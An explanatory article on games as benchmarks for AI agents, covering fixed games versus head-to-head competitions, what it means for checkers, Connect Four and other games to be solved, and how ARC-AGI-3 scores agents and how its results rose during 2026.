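# Games as benchmarks for AI agents: what is measured when a game is solved and when it is played against rivals

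## Games played alone and games played against others

A game benchmark measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how well it plays a game. Such tests are nearly as old as the field. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, in the 1950s, was among the first programs to learn from experience, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs have since learned to play Atari video games from the screen image alone and have surpassed the best human Go players. Many of the systems researchers now test on games are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that lets them make moves. Games are useful as benchmarks because they have built-in scoring and a computer can usually run them many times at little cost.

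In some of these benchmarks, every system plays the same game and researchers record how well it did, while in others the systems play each other and researchers record who won. Both kinds of result are sometimes reported as chess-style ratings, but results from head-to-head play also depend on the opponents, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge how well a system did.

### The parts of a test

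An *agent* is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and does well or badly depending on the results. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as the level, the enemies and the physics of jumping in Super Mario Bros. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) also counts the scoring rules and the reactions of any built-in adversary as part of the environment. An *action* is one choice by the agent, such as a chess move or a button held down for one frame of a video game. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns for what happened, such as points in Pac-Man, or 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss in chess. An *episode* is one play of the game from its starting position to its end.

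Under their deliberately minimal definition, a game is a formal system of rules with a variable, measurable outcome. Different outcomes have different values, and an agent can influence which one occurs. They adapted this from the game scholar Jesper Juul, whose definition also required a player who exerts effort and feels attached to the result. They dropped those requirements because a test of machine intelligence that assumed such a player would assume what it was meant to test.

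A *benchmark* is one or more games with a procedure for turning play into comparable scores. A language model produces only text, so it also needs a *harness*, software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave each model three commands (show the board, list the legal moves, make a move) and started a fresh conversation for every move. A model lost if it failed to give a valid command three times in a row or went ten conversational turns without making a move. In the first round, the opponent picked legal moves at random. The 29 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning still lost an average of 71.9% of their games by breaking this protocol, and only 2.8% by checkmate.

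Given figures like those, the agent being tested should be treated as the model and its harness together, not the model alone. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. On Game Arena, a public platform from Google where AI models play matches, they count a model with a changed harness as a new submission.

A *human baseline* is the measured human performance that researchers compare an agent's result with, and how good the agent looks depends heavily on which humans they pick. Kolasani and colleagues used chess.com players as their baseline, and OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, came out slightly above average. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine video games, uses human world records, a much harsher comparison.

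*Held-out games* are test games that the organisers keep secret from developers so that nobody can prepare an agent for them. Stanford's General Game Playing Competition used such games, and its agents had to play each one from a complete description of its rules.

### What the result depends on

Let *V*(*a*, *g*) be the average result that agent *a* would get over many episodes of game *g*. A *fixed game* has the same rules, levels and built-in opponents for every agent tested, so *V*(*a*, *g*) is the only quantity to estimate. In a *competition*, the agents being evaluated play each other, so the average also depends on the opponent and becomes *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*), where *b* is the opposing agent, or all the other players if the game takes more than two. To give each agent a single score, the organisers have to combine its results against different opponents, so the score depends on the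 *pool*, the set of agents entered.

An *absolute score* depends only on the agent and the game, while a *relative rating* also depends on the other agents in the pool. A leaderboard shows absolute scores if adding another agent cannot change the existing agents' numbers. Their ranks can still change, since a newcomer that does better can push an agent from third place to fourth without affecting its score.

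In 2011, Schaul and colleagues defined an absolute measure of ability for games that connect to a single agent, and a relative one for games with more players. Organisers can use the relative measure to build a ladder or a ranking such as Elo, the chess rating system. Schaul and colleagues thought it might describe an agent more richly than a single absolute number, though it would be "not quite as objective". In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) call the two cases agent versus task and agent versus agent, where the task is to beat another agent. The reason they give for accepting a score that depends on the pool of opponents is that once agents have trained far past human level by playing against themselves, researchers have little left to measure them against except each other.

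*Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts recent benchmarks the same way, into those that test one agent for its "absolute capabilities" and those that compare agents. "Absolute" here means only that other entrants don't affect the score, which still depends on the harness, the choice of levels and the time limit.

### The same title on both sides

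The name of the game does not settle which kind of test it is. Zhu and colleagues list rock-paper-scissors, tic-tac-toe and Reversi among the contents of single-agent benchmarks, though each of those games needs two players. What makes this possible is that a frozen opponent behaves like part of the game. Schaul and colleagues take Deep Blue as their example of a fixed adversary, and they add the length of its program and its computing time to the complexity of the game, as if the adversary belonged to the environment. In the notation above, hold *b* constant and the pair (*g*, *b*) becomes a new game *g*′, so that *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*) is just *V*(*a*, *g*′). Chess against Deep Blue and chess against a random mover are then two different fixed games, one of them far harder. (The random mover counts as fixed because every agent faces the same odds.)

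Kolasani and colleagues used chess as a fixed game in this sense. After the round against the random mover, they had the stronger models play Dragon 1, a chess engine with numbered skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to an Elo rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further level adds about 125. They held the engine's ratings constant, played 30 games per level and calculated the rating that best fitted each model's results. The estimate for o3 on its low setting was about 758. This is an absolute score, even though it is in Elo points, because adding other models could not change it. It may still be wrong, since the engine's own ratings are estimates.

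Game Arena runs chess as a competition. Plomecka and colleagues report 8,838 games among 39 models, with the lowest-rated model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 is next at 50, and o3 is at 931. If the organisers removed Sonnet 4.5 and set Opus 4.6 to zero, o3's rating would drop to roughly 881 with no change in its play. The gaps between models would stay the same, but they also depend on the games this particular pool played, and Plomecka and colleagues state that all their ratings are conditional on the pool. o3's chess ratings of 931 and 758 are therefore on different scales, and the difference between them is not meaningful.

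Pokémon is also played both alone and against others. *The PokéAgent Challenge*, a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, had a Battling Track, where agents fight two-player Pokémon battles, and a Speedrunning Track, where an agent works through the role-playing game by itself. Neither the game's title nor the word "multi-agent" reliably shows whether an agent faces opponents. In *PokéAI*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025) call their system for Pokémon Red multi-agent because one language-model module plans, another acts and a third checks whether the action worked. All three modules serve a single player in a fixed game, so they count as one agent for evaluation.

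### Hard cases

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible and post their times on public leaderboards. They compete fiercely, but each time depends only on the player and the game, so a speedrun is a fixed game with an absolute score. On the stretch of Pokémon Blue up to the first gym badge, Fujinuma and colleagues measured 160,021 frames for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 283,474 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 477,140 for xAI's Grok 4.6. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

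A result given as a percentage of the world record depends on the record as well as the run. Opus 5 needed 396% of the record time, but if a human player cut the record by a tenth, the same run would stand at 440%. Its frame count would not change. Percentages are therefore comparable only when everyone uses the same record.

SpeedrunBench sometimes uses one agent's play in another agent's test. On SuperTux, an open-source platform game, it gave each model a complete recording of a 9,498-frame run by GPT-5.6 Sol and 200 turns to shorten it. All seven models ended between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. Six models also started without the recording, and five of them cleared the level about four to five times faster than they had with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's slow route evidently held the others back. This is still a fixed game by the definition, because every model received the same recording and the recording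 doesn't change when a new agent enters.

Suppose two agents race on separate Tetris boards, and whoever clears more lines in ten minutes wins. If the boards do not interact and neither agent can see the other's, each line count is an absolute score, and the match is just a comparison of the two scores afterwards. In many two-player versions of Tetris, though, clearing lines adds junk rows to the rival's board, so the agents are playing against each other. Even without junk rows, a visible scoreboard might have the same effect, since an agent that knows it is behind can take more risks.

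Even when players cannot affect each other's boards, the ranking can depend on whether the organisers publish average scores or win rates. Suppose agent A clears exactly 40 lines every time, while agent B clears 50 lines in six games out of ten and none in the rest. A has the higher average, 40 lines to B's 30, but B wins 60% of the races between them.

Game Arena includes a test much like this. In its Coin Game, two teams of two collect coloured coins, each team on a private grid that the other cannot see, and both members of a team are copies of one model. Plomecka and colleagues describe the boards as "independent parallel rollouts", so the number of coins a team gathers depends on its model and the game, not on what the other team does. However, the ratings use only whether the team won, drew or lost, so they are relative even though the teams play separately. The organisers could have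 produced an absolute score from the same episodes by averaging the coins instead.

Cooperative games have several players but no rival. In Hanabi, each player sees everyone's hand except their own and relies on hints from the others. The group shares one score, with a maximum of 25. Researchers have mostly tested Hanabi agents in self-play, where copies of the same agent fill all the seats. This makes it a fixed game, because no other entrant takes part. Self-play scores are close to the maximum. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) cites averages of 24.08 for an agent named SAD and 24.61 for one named SPARTA.

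Scores can drop sharply when an agent's partners change. The same paper notes that agents trained by the same method in separate runs failed to cooperate with one another, presumably because they had settled on hinting conventions that the others didn't share. With human partners, the best documented average as of 2021 was 15.8, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The agent that achieved it played with members of a board game club, and its designers had built on SAD and trained it to cope with partners who play differently. A self-play score of 24 therefore accurately measures how well an agent plays with copies of itself, which is a narrower skill than playing Hanabi well with others.

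Whether the mixed-partner version counts as a fixed game depends on where the partners come from. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard et al., 2019), which proposed the game as a research problem, recommends held-out teams. In each trial, the agent under test sees ten games that a team has played among themselves, then takes one member's seat for a single game. The agent's memory is reset between trials, and there are at least 1,000 trials per team. If every agent meets the same held-out teams, those teams are part of the environment and the test is a fixed game. If the organisers drew the partners from the other entrants, each agent's score would depend on who else entered and should be read like a chess tournament result, even though all the players want the same outcome.

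### When the builders compete

Much of the confusion about the word "competition" arises because researchers can compete with each other even when their programs play alone. Researchers have long held contests in which they submit programs to play a game and the best program wins. In one that Schaul and colleagues mention, for Super Mario Bros. controllers, each controller runs through the levels alone, and its score would be the same if no other controller had been entered. Only the prize depends on the other entries. A team may copy a good idea from a rival between rounds, but it then enters a different agent, and the old agent's score does not change.

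In a Hanabi contest held at a 2018 games conference, entrants competed by submitting agents that cooperated with each other. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes its two tracks, a "mirror" track for self-play and a mixed track in which agents played with varied partners.

Poker is the more familiar arrangement, in which both the programs and the teams that build them compete. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes student teams building poker programs for a national tournament with a $100,000 grand prize. When these programs play each other, one program's winnings are another's losses, so a program's winnings depend as much on its opponents as on its own play.

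Results from the MindGames contest for language models, also held at NeurIPS 2025, suggest that an agent's ranking can depend on which opponents it faces. The contest drew 944 submissions from 76 teams. In its social deduction games, where players try to work out who is hiding what, the two divisions produced different rankings. *MINDGAMES* (2026) attributes this partly to matchmaking. Agents in one division met a broad pool of opponents that included some stable baseline players, while agents in the other mostly met opponents with ratings close to their own. The divisions also had different limits on computing power, so matchmaking doesn't fully explain the difference. The organisers treat comparisons across divisions as only a rough indication.

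## What it means for a game to be solved

A claim that AI has solved a game may mean that somebody has worked out perfect play, that an agent has reached the end of the game, that an agent has matched its human baseline, or that agents now score at the top of the benchmark's scale. These are different achievements, and in checkers decades passed between the first announcement that the game was solved and the proof.

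In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguish a game that is "publicly" solved, meaning that the media believe it is solved, from one that is "practically" solved, where a program is better than all humans but not perfect, and one that is "provably" solved. They trace checkers' reputation as a solved game to 1962, when Arthur Samuel's program won a single game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master but had never reached that grade. The press took this to mean that computers had overtaken people. Nealy beat the program in a match a year later without losing a game, but the reputation persisted and researchers moved to chess. More than thirty years later, Schaeffer and Lake still called that reputation a major obstacle to work on checkers.

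### Grades of perfect play

*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) gives the usual definitions for perfect play. They apply to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole position. The *game-theoretic value* of a position is the result if both sides play perfectly from there.

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when researchers know the value of the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Allis's example is Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw and in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then follow that same strategy and win. The players can't both win, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof doesn't show what it is.

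A game is *weakly solved* when researchers have a strategy for each side that, from the starting position, gets at least the game-theoretic value (the result when both sides play perfectly). It is *strongly solved* when they have such a strategy for every legal position. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is strongly solved, and its value is a draw. A player with only a weak solution to it will never lose but may miss a win when the opponent blunders, while a player with a strong solution will always go on to win.

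Allis also required that the strategy run on reasonable resources, by which he meant roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because a program that searched every line to the end would find the best move given enough time.

Connect Four has moved up these grades since 1988, when two people independently solved it as a win for the first player. By 1995 there was a database of every position eight moves into the game, and a computer could work out later positions in seconds, which made the solution strong in effect. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) then produced a complete table that lists every position as won, drawn or lost. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took one processor core 47 hours to compute. With best play on both sides, the first player starts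 in the centre and wins with the 41st disc, leaving one of the 42 cells empty.

Even in a strongly solved game, several moves may preserve a draw, and some of them will give a human opponent more chances to go wrong. Schaeffer and Lake therefore added a grade, *ultra-strongly solved*, for a strategy that also improves the chances of getting more than the game-theoretic value from an opponent who makes mistakes.

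### The checkers proof

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The computation began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

"Checkers Is Solved" worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, it computed the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. Each new position eventually leads to one with a known value or to a repetition, which is a draw. The resulting database covers 39 trillion positions. Another program searched forward from the opening until its lines of play reached the database. Checkers suits this approach because captures are compulsory, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

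The forward search could skip most of the game because proving that Black can at least draw requires considering every reply by White but only one good move for Black at each turn. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of all positions in the game. Of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, solving 19 was enough to determine the value of the starting position.

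The checkers result is a weak solution. The program can get at least a draw with either colour against any opponent, but if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win. A strong solution would need a value for all 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues thought it unlikely to come soon. They expected Othello to be the next popular game solved, and *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution in which perfect play also leads to a draw.

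### Best scores and guaranteed results

These grades don't carry over directly to a game with one player and a score. What such a game has instead is a best achievable average. In the notation of the previous section, it is the largest *V*(*a*, *g*) that any agent *a* could have in game *g*. For a game that always ends, one can calculate it backwards. Let *W*(*s*) be the best average number of points still to come from situation *s*. It is zero at the end of the game, and before that

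*W*(*s*) = the maximum, over the available actions, of the average of [points gained now + *W*(next situation)].

The value of *W* at the start is the optimum. No agent can average more, because the calculation uses the best action at every step.

*Ten times eighteen* (Böcker, 2012) works through a small example. In each of ten rounds, the player rolls three dice and writes the total in one of ten numbered slots, scoring the total multiplied by the slot number. Only the set of open slots affects the rest of the game, so there are 1,024 situations to evaluate. Suppose the first roll is a 10. Slot 5 earns 50 points and leaves slots worth 584.67 on average, for 634.67 altogether. Slot 4 earns 40 and leaves 594.43, for 634.43, so slot 5 is slightly better. Over the whole game, the best strategy averages 642.24 points, while filling slots at random averages 577.5. The highest possible score is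 990.

The same method works for Yahtzee played alone, where Verhoeff (1999) puts the optimum at about 254.59. An agent that learned the game by playing it, described by Pape (2026), in *Yahtzee*, had a median score of 241.78 over 100,000 games. (A median and an average are not quite the same thing, so the gap of 13 points is approximate.)

In a game against a rival, the average result *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*) changes with the opponent *b*, so there is no single best score to calculate. There is a best guarantee, though. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An agent can rely only on what it gets from its worst opponent, which is the minimum of *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*) over all *b*. The best guarantee is the maximum of that number over all agents. Looking from the other side, the opponent can pick the strategy that holds even the best reply to the lowest possible result. The guarantee can't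 exceed this limit, since an agent with the best guarantee might meet exactly that opponent. The minimax theorem, which Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, restate in a general form, says that in finite two-player games of this kind the two numbers are equal, provided the players may choose at random:

*v* = max over *a* of [min over *b* of *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*)] = min over *b* of [max over *a* of *V*(*a*, *g*, *b*)].

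This number *v* is the *minimax value*, and perfect play gets at least *v* on average against any opponent. In games such as checkers, it equals Allis's game-theoretic value, and the backward calculation finds it by taking the maximum on the player's turns and the minimum on the opponent's. Checkers has a value of 0. Connect Four has a value of 1 for the first player and −1 for the second, so a perfect second player loses to a perfect first player.

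The best score an agent can guarantee is often lower than the score it could get against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as -1, choosing each option with probability 1/3 averages 0 against every opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. Against someone who always plays rock, that strategy still averages 0, while always playing paper would win every time. If that rock player is a fixed part of the test, the game in effect has one player and the best possible average is 1. "Perfect play" therefore means getting the highest average score when the opponents are fixed, and the highest guaranteed average when they are not.

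### Where the meanings come apart

An agent can finish a game while playing it badly. Claude Opus 5 took almost four times the human record time to reach the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue, where the test ended. A program may also store the value of every position in a game and still never win. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) explains how this can happen in Nine Men's Morris, a board game in which pieces can move back and forth. If the program always picks a move labelled as winning, it may keep returning to earlier positions. The usual remedy is to store the number of moves to the win as well.

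Beating people doesn't require perfect play either. By 1996 the checkers program Chinook, built by Schaeffer's group, was much stronger than any human player. Its record of one loss in 242 games against the strongest players in the world is better evidence of this than its world title, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from their 1994 match for health reasons after six draws. But the loss shows that Chinook didn't play perfectly, and checkers wasn't solved until 2007. Chess is a similar case. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best human player, but nobody had worked out perfect play. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues expected that to remain true for a long time, since chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. Yet Schaul and colleagues recall that after Deep Blue's victory, commentators largely agreed that simple search plus a massive database had solved chess, so the game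 could not require intelligence.

In games of chance, a lucky score can also be mistaken for better-than-perfect play. Böcker's sample game of Ten Times Eighteen ends with 698 points, well above the optimum of 642.24, but the optimum is an average over many games, and one lucky game is little evidence about that average. Even averages take many games to settle. Verhoeff's optimal Yahtzee player averaged 254.51 in one run of a million games and 254.65 in another.

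The maximum score in a game may not correspond to perfect play. Suppose a benchmark gives 100 points for clearing a level within a minute. An agent that takes 59 seconds and one that takes 35 both score 100, although the slower one still has plenty to learn. Similarly, Böck's Connect Four table labels quick and slow wins alike, so he had to add a separate search to find the fastest win. In other games, even a perfect player will almost never reach the maximum score, which is 990 points in Ten Times Eighteen.

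### Whether a solved game stays solved

Once a game has been solved for perfect play, it stays solved as long as the proof contains no error, even if the game is played against rivals. No future checkers program will beat one that follows the 2007 proof. That program could still fail to win a tournament, because if it draws every game, a newcomer that draws with it and beats everyone else will finish ahead.

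When an agent completes a game, later entrants can't change that result, but it comes from only one run. If the game or the agent involves chance, the next attempt may fail, so a completion rate over many attempts is more informative than a single success.

A result that matches a human baseline is less secure. It stands if the baseline is a fixed set of measurements, but a person who improves can overturn a claim that an agent plays better than the best human, much as a new entrant can overturn a tournament result. The claim that Samuel's program was better than Nealy stood for about a year. A maximum score is safer because newcomers can only equal it, but the organisers can raise the maximum or add harder levels.

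Changes to the rules affect all four kinds of claim, including proofs. Schaeffer and Lake count more than 150 documented variants of checkers, and the proof covers one of them. Even in that variant, tournament organisers choose the first three moves at random because experts find the standard starting position boring, and the 19 openings in the proof don't give the value of every start a player might receive. A software update can matter as much as a new rule. If an agent finished a video game by exploiting a bug that the developers later fix, somebody has to run the test again.

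A new harness doesn't change the value of checkers, but it can stop an agent from achieving it. Schaeffer and colleagues stored only the top of their proof, because the whole would have taken tens of terabytes. When a game runs past the stored part, their program recomputes the rest, which took about two minutes per search on 2007 computers. Under a limit of ten seconds per move, the same program on the same machine could not have relied on its proof. In the chess games of Kolasani and colleagues, language models often lost by breaking the harness's protocol, and a model with a perfect strategy might lose the same way. When the harness changes, researchers have to measure completions and top scores again and repeat any comparisons with humans.

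## How a score in a fixed game is made: the case of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 short puzzle games that tests how efficiently an agent learns a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. The games are fixed, and an agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform. The best score rose from 0.5% at launch to 100% in November. Interpreting these scores correctly requires knowing how the foundation chose the games, which people it compared the agents with, and how much each agent could remember between moves.

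### The games

The foundation's two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to act before it can learn anything.

On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game accepts some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so in some games a newcomer has thousands of possible moves. Nothing on the grid changes until the agent acts, so slow thinking does no harm.

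The opening instructions are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", followed by a request to reply with an action. The agent knows which actions are available but has to find out by experiment what they do and what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, lists what the designers could assume players understand: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numerals or pictures of familiar things, and green never means "go". Their titles are four-character codes, such as ls20, so that they don't reveal the goal.

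Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Checks against luck and against people

Winning a game is little evidence of learning if an agent can do it by pressing keys at random, so the designers tested every game with random players. In one check, a random player given a million steps had to fail every level after the tutorial. The designers also mapped the situations a player could reach and the actions connecting them, which let them bound the chance of a lucky win. They accepted a level if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with tutorials, such as the first level of ls20, which random play has a 1 in 355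 chance of solving.

They then tested the games on members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at the 414 candidate games. Each participant received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and got no more explanation than the AI agents would. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed all its levels.

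When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it does not mean that a typical person solves all of them. The counts in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays of the 25 public games, or about 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

### Public and private games

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models. The companies agree to retain no data, but these games still carry some risk of a leak because the foundation has to send them to the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55, the *fully private* set, for its prize competition.

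ARC Prize published so few games because it believes that frontier models had trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks, either on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)", the correct code for green in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned any colour codes. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones.

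Scores on the public and semi-private sets are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize's own documents contradict each other about which set is harder. According to the paper, the designers made the public games easier. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fit the paper better, since it scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness.

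### The scoring rule

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that an agent completes, it divides the human baseline *h*, a number of actions, by the number of actions *a* that the agent took, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent scores 100% if it takes 10, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Without the squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. Only actions sent to the game count, so an agent can reason for thousands of words before each move without losing points. However, ARC Prize reports the cost of the run alongside the score.

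ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions, counting only the people who completed it. If two people are in the middle, it uses the higher of their action counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four people finished or five. Because each level has its own ranking, the baselines within one game can come from different people.

The level scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ then go into a weighted average, in which later levels count for more:

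game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The total is the plain average of the game scores. Here is an invented five-level game in which the agent gets stuck on the last level:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
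| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%, even though the agent completed four of the five levels. An agent that completed only the first three levels, all at the human baseline, would score slightly higher, at 6/15, or 40%.

The paper uses five levels in its formula, but the public games have between six and ten. The first three levels are worth 6/21 of the score, or 29%, in a six-level game and 6/55, or 11%, in a ten-level one. A low score may therefore come from an agent that plays the early levels as well as people do but then gets stuck.

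#### The two caps

An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score more than 100% on a level. ARC Prize limits this bonus because an agent might find an exploit that finishes a 20-action level in two actions, and that level's score would then outweigh the scores from the rest of the game.

The paper gives two incompatible limits on a level's score. Its formula caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also set the maximum at 115%.

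The score for the whole game is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it played them.

Together, the caps let fast levels make up for a slow one. Under the current rules, an agent that earns the maximum bonus on the first four of five levels can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could use 68% more. An agent can therefore be somewhat less efficient than humans on a level and still reach 100%, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating human efficiency on every level.

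#### The action cut-off

In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, because long runs with expensive models can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%. The paper's example of the formula uses an agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10, but an official test would stop that agent at 50 actions and score the level zero.

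The paper calls the effect of the cut-off negligible because such slow levels earn almost no credit anyway. This is true of the level on which the agent is stuck, but the levels come in sequence, so an agent that has to stop also loses its chance at all the later ones. An agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 of five and would match the baseline on the others would score 87% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it. Few agents are likely to be that uneven, but one that explores heavily at first and then plays well would lose a lot.

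#### A change in the rule

At launch, the baseline was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score on each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize soon changed both the baseline and the cap, and the paper, dated 20 April 2026, describes the new version.

One reason was luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without the necessary information, and a wrong choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. Because the baseline was close to the best run, those who chose wrongly scored lower. The other reason was that people who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point. Its changelog records the new scoring and also lists new versions of 15 of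 the 25 public games, so scores from before and after that date should be compared with care, even on games with the same name.

### Results from March to November 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. The large gains began in July.

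| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private | Official |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | Official |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | Official |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's own |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard |
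| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Semi-private | Probably Provider Adapter |

"Official" here means the single minimal setup that ARC Prize used for every company before it began reporting two harnesses in September. The last entry comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model release without the harness used. The score listed for GPT-6 is the adapter result, 99.95%, rather than the 62.7%, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 is most likely an adapter result too. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that 100% as the first perfect score on the benchmark.

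By then several other models had scored nearly as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% on 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% the next day. But xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 10.05% in September, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

Small differences near the top of this list mean little. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary if the model played again. It also often tests a model at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives adapter scores of 98.4% at medium effort, 99.9% at high, 98.4% at extra high and 98.6% at maximum. These scores show no steady trend, and the headlines use the highest one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports only one effort setting because the testing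 window was short.

### What the two harnesses keep between moves

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what GPT-6 Astra could retain between turns. Many current models write out private reasoning before they reply. In a long game, this might include guesses about what a key does, plans for the next ten moves and theories that have already failed. A harness can pass this reasoning on to the next turn or discard it.

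The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It carries forward the notes the model saves and discards the rest of its reasoning before the next move. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. When the conversation grows too long, it applies *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

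OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on simple-looking puzzles. They examined the model's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

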